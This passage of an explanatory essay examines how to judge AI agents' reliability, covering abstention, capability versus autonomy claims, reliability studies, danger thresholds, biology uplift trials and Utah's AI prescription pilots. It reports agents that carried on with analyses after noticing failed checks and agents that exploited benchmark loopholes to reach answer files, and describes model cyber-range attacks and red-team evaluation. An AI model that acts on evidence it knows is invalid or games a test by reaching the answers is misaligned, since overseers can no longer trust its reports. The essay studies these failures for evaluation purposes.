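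The researchers made two versions of the same decision by changing only the data. The agent should continue in the "go" version, where the check succeeds, and stop or switch to another analysis in the "no-go" version, where it fails. An agent that always stops would therefore do badly on the go versions.

Across 13 models, agents chose correctly in 92% of the matched go decisions but only 19% of the no-go decisions, where a failed check meant they should stop or switch. Failing to notice the problem explains only part of this gap. Agents reported the failed check's result correctly in 272 no-go decisions, but correctly stopped or switched in only 71 of them. In 174 of the other 201, the failed check appears in the agent's log before the analysis that it ruled out.

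The scoring is strict, because a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports estimated that 47% of no-go decisions led to a report that acted on invalid evidence (interval 31% to 61%). By their standard, agents were right about 50% of the time on no-go decisions and 75% on go decisions. This gap is much smaller than under the strict scoring, but agents still produce far too many bad reports to be relied on to stop themselves.

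Agents may continue when they should stop because they assume that only a finished analysis counts as completing the task. When the instructions were changed so that a justified stop also counted, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on no-go decisions, where the agent should stop, rose from 23% to 79%. Its success rate on go decisions, where the agent should continue, fell from 82% to 67%. The test has 52 no-go decisions and 248 go decisions, so Astra gained about 29 correct stops and lost about 37 correct continuations. The new instructions are therefore worth using only if wrongly continuing is at least 1.3 times as bad as wrongly stopping. For the other 12 models, the success rate on no-go decisions stayed below 50%.

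Abstention also depends on the field and the wording of the instructions. Instructions that stated the statistical rules without mentioning completion helped DeepSeek's model with almost no downside, but made Astra stop far too often. In a smaller set of genetics tasks, three OpenAI models chose correctly in 62 of 72 no-go decisions. An owner therefore has to test abstention on the agent's own work, using its actual instructions.

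### When handing back doesn't help

Abstention works worst on failures that look like successes. In the opening example, the agent didn't recognise the five failures that remain, and a customer or employee may not recognise them either. If the 15 failures it handed back would have cost only $10 each, because anyone would have spotted them, and the other five cost $130 each, the average is still $40. But abstention now gains $100 instead of $550, even though the success rate on attempted tasks is 94% in both cases.

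Most of the failed attempts in Thinkingbox were of this kind. An owner should therefore audit a random sample of the tasks an agent keeps, including those with high confidence, because reading only the tasks it hands back would never reveal these failures.

Stopping halfway can also do harm. An agent that cancels a customer's flight and then hands the task back before booking another may leave the customer worse off than if it had never started. In Chow's rule, *h* then includes that harm. If a failure costs $40 and stopping halfway costs $30, the threshold falls to 20%, so an agent with a 25% chance of finishing should continue. If stopping costs at least as much as failing, the agent should never stop. It is therefore best to abstain before the first irreversible step, though the agent may have the least information then about how the task will go. Designers can help by having the agent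 find the new flight and check its price before it cancels the old one.

Coverage can also exaggerate how much work a system saves. Suppose an office has 60 easy cases that take five minutes each and 40 hard ones that take 45 minutes each. A system that handles all the easy cases has 60% coverage but saves only 14% of the staff's time. Its success rate may be high because it leaves the hard cases to staff.

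An average can hide a kind of work that a system never does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one index to another model, but refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions from another tester, Vals AI. These refusals reflect the developer's safety policy, not uncertainty, but a biologist still gets almost no answers from it. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the other model's answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure, so readers could see what the other model contributed.

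Finally, the people who receive the uncertain cases may simply approve whatever the agent suggests. If they correct a share *d* of the 15 failures in the opening example and approve the five good results, then

overall success rate = (80 + 15*d*) / 100

The success rate is 95% if reviewers correct every failure and 80%, the same as without abstention, if they approve everything. An owner can measure *d*, the share of failures reviewers catch, by slipping known errors into the queue, and might raise it by withholding the agent's suggestion until the reviewer has formed an opinion.

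### Whether a system that keeps 60% of cases can do the job

Suppose one agent attempts 100 requests and succeeds at 60. A second agent attempts 60 of the same requests, succeeds at 57, and hands back the other 40. On an ordinary benchmark the first agent scores three points higher, but it produces 40 failures that somebody must find, while the second produces three.

Whether the second agent "can do" the job depends partly on whether the job includes passing cases on. People say a family doctor can do her job even though she refers some patients to specialists, because referring them is part of it. They wouldn't say the same of a night-shift nurse who hands back 40% of emergencies when nobody else is there to take them. For the shop, it is most accurate to say that the agent can do part of the job, and to specify which part.

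Some published levels already allow this without giving numbers. SAE's Level 4 for cars, for example, doesn't require the conditions for driverless operation to cover any particular share of journeys. A fuller definition for the shop's agent might have three requirements, tested on refund requests drawn at random from its normal work:

- it completes at least 70% of them
- it succeeds at more than 99% of those it completes
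- it leaves the records unchanged when it hands one back.

The minimum coverage stops a developer from meeting the 99% requirement with a system that keeps only a few trivial requests and hands back the rest. The developer must also fix the confidence threshold before the test, because otherwise it could choose one afterwards that excludes every failure. Demonstrating 99% success requires 299 completed requests without a failure, so at 70% coverage the test needs about 427 requests.

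No single pair of minimums for coverage and success rate will suit every buyer. An agent that attempts 60% of requests and succeeds on 99% of those completes about 59 of every 100 requests correctly and gets fewer than one wrong. One that attempts 95% and succeeds on 90% of those completes about 86 correctly and gets nine or ten wrong. A manager who leaves the agent alone overnight should probably choose the first, and a programmer who reads every result before using it may prefer the second. Developers could serve both by publishing the success rate at several levels of coverage.

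## Claims of capability and claims of autonomy

The same success rate can be good enough for a programmer who reads every result but too low for a manager who leaves the agent alone overnight. The programmer needs only a capability claim, while the manager needs an autonomy claim.

The argument that the two claims need different standards goes like this:

1. A capability claim is that a result is within a system's reach under stated conditions.
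2. One success shows that the result is within reach, unless chance alone could easily have produced it.
3. If a checker can pick out the success and nobody acts on the failures, a failed attempt costs only the computing time and the check.
4. With a good checker, a capability claim can therefore rest on a low success rate.
5. An autonomy claim is that people can leave the system to do the task without checking each result, so every failure takes effect.
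6. An autonomy claim therefore depends on how often the system fails across all the work it will get, and on what those failures cost. One success is almost no evidence about either.

This argument is weaker if no good checker exists or if using one costs too much. It is also weaker if uncaught failures do no harm.

### OpenAI's 372 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

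The 372 problems represent a hit rate of 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. If only full solutions count, the rate is about 5.9%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had a rate of 45%, but a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the problems were.

A rate of 9.3% is impressive here because these were open problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. In one paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and nobody had previously excluded them from any strip of fixed width. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". That proof would support a capability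 claim even if the model had failed on everything else. Anyone making that claim would have to mention a larger budget, though, because OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this result.

Mathematicians also need to find a proof only once, so it doesn't matter much whether the model would find it again. The failed attempts were also inexpensive. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts took as much time and money as successful ones, dividing by the success rate gives 32 hours and about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, while mathematicians can spend years on a problem of this kind.

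A payroll system with the same 9.3% success rate would pay 372 of a company's 4,000 employees correctly and 3,628 wrongly. A competent clerk gets nearly all of them right. Having people check the system's work would hardly help, because they would have to work out each employee's pay again. The system would also have to get all 4,000 payslips right again every month, so even a 99% success rate would leave 40 people with the wrong pay each time.

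### How good the checker was

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that somebody still has to make sure the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper. It gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

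This comparison is easy for the zeta function result because the Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A reader can check those lines instead of working through a 199-page paper. Other results are harder to check. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

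Papers without Lean code need a human checker. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none with Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. By 10 October, 14 other papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier mathematics.

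Three withdrawals out of 722 barely weaken the capability claim, since they don't make the other proofs wrong. But they illustrate the danger of leaving work unchecked, because one mistake ruined all three papers. An agent working alone constantly builds on its own earlier steps, and no one else removes the faulty ones.

According to TechSpot, mathematicians also objected that they can't examine the model. This matters little for the capability claim, because a correct proof is correct whatever produced it. It matters a lot for an autonomy claim, because someone who planned to use the model's answers unchecked would need to know how consistent it is and how it fails. Outsiders can't test its consistency by giving it the same problem ten times, and the success rate alone doesn't show whether, on the other 3,628 problems, the model gave a false proof or reported that it had found no proof.

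The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system could be a step toward AGI, or could just be exploiting Lean and artificial training data in a field where computers can verify answers. He also complained that nobody knew the failure rate, but the count of 4,000 problems puts it at about 91%. His doubt about other fields is reasonable. A proof shows what the model can do in mathematics. In a field without a checker, a model that was right just as often would be much less useful, because nobody could tell which of its answers were right.

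### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues measured several things that a claim of autonomy depends on. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and the 26 clean airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also had another model write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields.

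They grouped their 12 measures under four headings:

- consistency, which covers whether repeated attempts end the same way, take similar steps and use similar amounts of computing
- robustness, the share of its original success rate that an agent keeps when conditions change
- predictability, how well its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, how often it breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

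For a task with an observed success rate *p*, the score for consistent outcomes is

(2*p* − 1)²

so five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide rare but catastrophic harm.

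Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost nonexistent on GAIA, although newer models did break fewer rules. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

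The study's first results covered models released up to January 2026, and its final version added newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton's online tracker, all the new models had noticeably higher success rates, but their reliability rose much more slowly. The tracker also shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. It has no results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the pattern may have changed.

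The overall reliability score probably understates how far agents have come toward working alone. An agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent, and a weak agent can score high on robustness because it has little success to lose. On the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds in 17% of attempts and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate succeeds in 80% and scores 0.85. Their scores for consistent outcomes are even closer, at 0.80 and 0.85.

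An owner who wants to leave an agent unsupervised cares more about the share of tasks on which it succeeds every time. The success rate and the consistency score together give upper and lower limits for that share. If both come from the same five attempts per task, the most accurate agent succeeded all five times on between 61% and 75% of tasks, and the least accurate on at most about 10%. That is a large improvement, but the most accurate agent still failed at least once on at least a quarter of the tasks, so the researchers' main conclusion still holds.

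Consistency also depends on the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so no single figure could justify letting the model do both kinds of work unsupervised.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They also suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work, but they don't propose any figures. Leaving the figures open is sensible because the minimum should depend on the consequences of an error, which are different for a wrong film recommendation and a wrong refund.

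### Whether better models make reliability measures redundant

Two models with the same success rate below 100% can differ greatly in consistency, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did on Thinkingbox. One objection to the Princeton study is that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because capable enough models will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with a 100% success rate is perfectly consistent, but they reply that current models are far from 100% on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

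How close to 100% does a model have to be before the objection works? For an agent with an average success rate *a*,

share of tasks with at least one failure in *k* attempts ≤ *k* × (1 − *a*)

If a system's average success rate is 99.9%, at most 0.5% of tasks can fail at least once in five attempts, so a separate consistency test would add little. At an average of 90%, the limit is 50%, and the true share of tasks that fail at least once could be anywhere from 10% to nearly 50%.

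Even an average success rate near 100% covers only the conditions tested. A model could succeed on 99.9% of tasks as the tester worded them and do much worse when customers use their own words. The average also counts a typing error and a deleted database as one failure each. So the objection is right about consistency for very accurate models, but robustness and safety would still need separate tests.

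### When somebody reviews the work

Claims about coding assistants fall between claims of capability and claims of autonomy. The assistant writes the code by itself, but a programmer reads it before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues say these assistants are popular despite their imperfect reliability because this review makes a bad suggestion annoying instead of dangerous.

The reading takes time, though. Suppose a programmer needs *r* minutes to review the assistant's version of a change and *h* minutes to make the change herself, which she does whenever she rejects that version. By the break-even rule for checked work, with her time in place of money, an assistant with success rate *p* saves time when

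*p* > *r*/*h*

If the change would take her an hour and the review takes 15 minutes, the threshold is 25%. An assistant that succeeds 60% of the time saves her 21 minutes per change on average. If the code is unfamiliar and the review takes 45 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%, and the same assistant adds nine minutes to her work. Checkers such as Lean are valuable because they make *r* small, even when *h* is measured in years.

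Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying results.

Review also limits how much an agent can usefully produce. At 15 minutes each, 100 changes a day take 25 hours to review, which is more than three people can do in eight-hour days. A team with one reviewer must discard most of the changes or skim them. Reviewers are more tempted to skim as the agent improves, because someone who finds one bad change in a hundred has little reason to read the next one closely. For every change the reviewer only skims, the team is relying on an autonomy claim, even if its policy still requires a person to approve everything.

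### Weak systems that can safely run alone

Some people would argue that autonomy doesn't require a high success rate. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design choice in their levels, and a developer can give a weak system a lot of autonomy by limiting what the system can affect. An agent that sorts a company's old newsletters by topic might put one in three into the wrong folder. If it can't delete or send anything and staff can still search the archive, nobody needs to check its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that a less capable system can be highly reliable "within its envelope", the range of conditions it was built for.

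OpenAI's model is an even better example. It attempted most of its problems from a single prompt and made no progress on nine out of ten, and those failures caused no harm.

This counter-argument is right that an unchecked failure may have only a trivial effect, so an autonomy claim doesn't always need a success rate of 99%. Limits on what an agent can do may also protect its owner better than a high success rate does. If a shop's agent can refund at most $2,000 a day, the shop can't lose more than that per day in refunds, however badly the agent performs.

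A claim that an AI system can work autonomously needs evidence both that the system gets the work done and that its failures are tolerable. Restrictions can make a system safe to leave alone without making it able to do the job. If a company restricts a payroll system with a 9% success rate tightly enough to prevent wrong payments, it also prevents most of the right ones, and most employees still have to be paid some other way.

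The restrictions need testing too, because an owner who assumes that an agent can't reach something may well be wrong. When the Princeton researchers audited their own GAIA setup, they found three loopholes through which agents could reach the answers. Agents could open a folder that held a file with the correct answer, and in many cases they went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The third loophole was a file path that revealed the benchmark's name. The researchers have closed all three.

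### What an autonomy level should state

An autonomy level such as "approver" or "observer" describes the user's role. It becomes an autonomy claim only when the developer also states which tasks it covers, how often the agent completes them without help, and how often it succeeds on every attempt when people repeat or reword a request. The developer should also state what the agent has permission to change, the most damage it could do with those permissions, how the limits were tested, and which results people still check.

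A shop could state its claim of autonomy for an AI agent in one paragraph. The agent handles refund requests of up to $50, and nobody reviews its decisions. In a test on 1,000 requests drawn at random from the previous month, it got four wrong, the most it could get wrong and still show a success rate above 99% at 95% confidence. Testers also gave it 100 of those requests in five different wordings each, and it handled 98 of them correctly in all five. It can pay out at most $2,000 a day and can't change any other record. A security team spent a week trying to get it past those limits and failed.

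If the shop switches to a new model or raises the refund limit, that test no longer supports the claim. An employee should then go back to checking the refunds until somebody repeats the test.

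## Claims of danger and claims of readiness for use

An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts can be dangerous even if it is too unreliable for ordinary use. If it breaks into a company's network at that rate, an attacker who makes 59 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting in at least once. But a manager could not sensibly rely on it to repair the network if it failed 19 times out of 20.

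A claim that a system can't do something dangerous is about the best result anyone could get from it, while a claim that it is ready for use is about the results its users will ordinarily get. To rule out a danger, evaluators need an upper bound on the success rate, so they should use skilled prompting, good tools, a large budget and many tries, and switch off any safeguards that an attacker might get around. To show readiness, they need a lower bound, so they should test the product as sold, using requests that ordinary customers have worded themselves.

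If an agent succeeds once in 20 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 22% or as low as 0.26%, each bound at 95% confidence. Someone assessing danger should plan for the upper bound, because at a 22% success rate an attacker who tries 13 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A cautious buyer should plan for the lower bound, or about one success in 390 attempts.

### How many failures rule out a danger

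A 1% chance per try gives an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success over 300 tries. Suppose testers make 300 attempts themselves and all of them fail. By the zero-failure calculation, with successes and failures swapped, they have shown only that the success rate is below about 1%, so an attacker with 300 tries might still have a 95% chance. After *n* failed attempts by the testers, the highest chance that an attacker with *m* tries could have, at 95% confidence, is

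1 − 0.05^(*m*/*n*)

To bring this down to 5%, the testers need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker. If the attacker has 300 tries, the testers need about 17,500 failures in a row, and few evaluators could run that many attempts at tasks that take hours.

The formula assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, that failures have little consequence for the attacker and that every try has the same independent chance. These assumptions roughly hold when searching for a hidden flag in a hacking exercise. They hold much less well in biology, where somebody with 300 sets of instructions, three of them correct, would have to test them in a laboratory for weeks at a time. Repeated attempts on a real network may also alert its defenders. Anyone who claims that a system is safe should therefore state how many tries a realistic attacker would get. The formula also leaves out attackers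 who write better prompts than the testers did.

### Who pays for each mistake

When evaluators wrongly call a dangerous system safe, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in its release. If they make the opposite error, the developer loses sales and users lose a useful tool. Wrongly approving a system as ready for use harms customers or patients, while wrongly rejecting it harms the people it would have helped.

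The break-even formula for failures also applies to releases. Let *q* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *C* the cost of restricting it if it isn't. Restricting it is better when

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the harm is 99 times the cost of restrictions, a 1% probability of danger is enough to justify them. But a developer that would bear the whole cost and only a tenth of the harm does best for itself by waiting until the probability exceeds 9%. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the threshold.

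### Thresholds in safety frameworks

The leading developers' safety frameworks define dangerous levels of ability mostly in words. The test in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same year, it is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain such weapons. Neither definition specifies how often the help has to work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful help for a novice.

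Developers apply numerical thresholds to individual tests, and their staff then judge what the combined results mean. For example, OpenAI counted a hacking exercise as solved if o3 succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Under this rule, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would get credit for an exercise 46% of the time, and one with a 1% chance would get credit 11% of the time. Twelve attempts would therefore usually miss the second model's ability, but an attacker using that model for 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

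Google DeepMind's framework adds early-warning tests with alert thresholds set to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level. Crossing an alert threshold leads to closer study, so the company can set it low without blocking every model that crosses it.

The UK's AISI also presents a few successes as further evidence that models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. It had a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview attempt two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for testing attacks. The model completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

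With a 50% threshold, the model would count as able to complete the first range but not the second, which would be a poor way to judge danger. Three successes in ten tries show at 95% confidence that the true rate is above about 9%, and even at 9% an attacker would need only 33 tries for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But 3 in 10 would be too low for a security firm that wanted to sell automated tests of its clients' networks.

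The ranges had no active defenders, and the model began with access to the network. The counts are therefore evidence of risk to small, undefended networks that an attacker has already entered, but much weaker evidence of risk to well-defended ones.

### What a result of "no significant difference" rules out

Evaluators can also test danger by measuring how much a model helps a person. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on laboratory tasks that stand in for producing a virus. The models were the best available in mid-2025, with their safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off.

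Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference is far from statistically significant.

This result is good evidence against the largest effects that people had feared. The researchers planned the trial assuming completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had little power to detect smaller effects. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

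If 1,000 similar novices attempted the same tasks, 66 would finish at the rate of the group without AI. At the top of the interval, about 172 would finish with AI, so the trial can't rule out that AI would produce over 100 extra successes. A trial would need about 350 people in each group, over four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6% to 12%.

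Some of the other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data are also consistent with no benefit.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were novices, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and later models and better tools could help more. However, a real project would be harder than the trial's tasks because it would also require getting the materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

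*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on a computer instead of in a laboratory, found a very different result: access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Both studies can be right, because answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. An evaluator who wants to rule out danger shouldn't dismiss the computer-based result because of the laboratory one, since an experienced biologist might be able to use the better answers.

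The laboratory trial would also fail as evidence of readiness. A college could hardly justify replacing its laboratory instructors with these models when only 5% of students completed the core tasks.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even a very low failure rate can matter once millions of people use a system. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one response out of a million, a test with 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of finding an example, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 daily.

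In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare bad responses from small tests in which none appear. They estimate each request's probability of producing a bad response, which they call its elicitation probability, rather than recording only whether it produced one. They then examine how the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of requests grows.

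Let *p* be the elicitation probability of the riskiest of *n* requests. For large *n*, the method assumes that

ln(1/*p*) = *C* × *n*^(−*γ*)

where *C* and *γ* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a dangerous response once in a million times, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 times. Each tenfold increase in requests then cuts ln(1/*p*) by a third. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 requests is once in about 460 responses, for 100,000 it is once in 60, and for a million it is once in 15. A developer could therefore see the problem coming without having observed a single dangerous response.

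The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more worrying because they make a developer overconfident.

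A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is still useful when the alternative is a test that finds nothing, though the error would be large for most purposes. The bigger weakness is that the forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test. Jones and colleagues expect that the method could extend to billions of requests, which would require only slightly more extrapolation on their chart, but they haven't tested this. They also assumed that future requests would resemble those in the test. Attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, so the method suits accidental failures in ordinary use better than determined misuse.

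Developers can also simulate ordinary use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often behaviours occur by running models on prompts like those of real users, but the estimates are less precise for rarer behaviours.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Nolla Health, a company with an app for treating acne, announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions. The app serves adults, excludes severe acne and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

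ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages, based on the company's account. In the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app has passed to a person. To advance, the app must reach 95% agreement with physicians and have no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

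ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs on some details. It mentions one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. More frequent reviews would reveal a problem sooner, but detecting rarer problems requires reviewing more cases.

The next table shows the chance of seeing at least one serious adverse event, assuming that each patient gets one prescription and that somebody notices every event.

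| True rate of serious events | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

A hundred patients without a serious event show only that the rate is below about 3%, and 500 show that it is below 0.6%. The pilot can therefore detect an app that often hurts people, but it will probably miss one that seriously harms one patient in 1,000.

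The agreement target is also less demanding than it looks. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the app meets the target, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true agreement rate exceeds 95% would require at most one disagreement in those 100 prescriptions.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. If the true figure is exactly 96%, the app has a 79% chance of meeting the current target with its first 100 patients, but only a 9% chance of meeting the stricter one. The stricter target would therefore usually hold back a good app, and the benefit would be small because a physician still reviews every case in the second stage. The current target makes sense at this point, though less so as the only evidence for the third stage, where most prescriptions go unreviewed.

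Agreement with physicians also doesn't show that an app's recommendations are correct. If two dermatologists would choose the same acne treatment only 90% of the time, some disagreements are matters of taste, and a 95% agreement score for an app might mean that reviewers tend to accept whatever it proposes.

Suppose that in the third stage the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician reviews 100. A mistake that affects one prescription in 100 has about a 65% chance of appearing in each month's sample. A mistake that affects one in 1,000 has about a 10% chance, so a reviewer would need ten months on average to come across it. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks of the one-year pilot, which leaves about nine months for the third. Side effects should reach a physician sooner, because physicians review all of those cases. The sample matters most for mistakes that patients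 don't notice, such as treating a different skin condition as acne.

The limits on what the app may prescribe protect patients from serious harm more than the numerical targets do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the state is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The state also counts handing a difficult case to a person as the tool working correctly. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim legal liability for harm from the app's output, so the company bears some of the cost of a wrong approval.

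Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, shows the problem with averages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs and that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Spread evenly, 250 prescriptions are about 1.3 per drug, so the AI could have advanced to the second stage before anyone had seen it handle some of the drugs. The state later changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance.

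### False alarms

Critics of a low threshold for danger argue that it will keep useful systems from people who need them. If one success is enough to raise an alarm, testers who try often enough will almost always raise one. Suppose they make 300 attempts at each of 50 dangerous tasks, and their checker wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000. A model that can't do any of the tasks would appear to succeed about 15 times.

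That problem is easy to fix, because people can read 15 records and discard the false successes. A harder problem is that some real successes have little to do with the model. In the study by Hong and colleagues, four novices with AI completed the core tasks. If the study had tested only that group, readers might have credited the models, but about as many people in the comparison group succeeded without them. Evaluators should therefore set a low threshold for investigating a danger and then ask how much the system adds to what people can already do.

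A developer can restrict a model's help with hacking while studying the ranges and still allow the model to do other tasks, such as translating letters. Critics are right that such restrictions also shut out people who defend networks. If every new model crosses the threshold, one success no longer distinguishes between them, so evaluators also need to report the cost and number of tries per success.

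### Choosing the convenient standard

Developers can also pick whichever of the two standards suits them. A company whose model succeeds in 5% of attempts could write in its safety report that the model fails 95% of the time, and advertise that it solves the problem within 100 tries, which would be true over 99% of the time. Both statements are accurate, but the safety report should give the success rate over many tries, and the advertising should give the rate for a single try.

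Requiring a single standard for everything would prevent this, but it would also give wrong answers. With a 95% threshold, a model that breaks into networks half the time would be judged safe. If one success were enough, a payroll system that is nearly always wrong would be judged ready for use. A better approach is to set the standard for each claim before testing, then publish the single-attempt success rate and the results over many attempts in both the safety report and the advertisement, so that readers can see that both describe the same model.

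In Utah, companies may propose their own benchmarks, but the state's AI office and the agency that regulates the field must approve them, and the state publishes the resulting agreement. An app that misses a benchmark can't advance. Developers of general models, by contrast, mostly write their own frameworks and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outside tests such as AISI's are therefore especially valuable when the developer would lose money by finding a danger.
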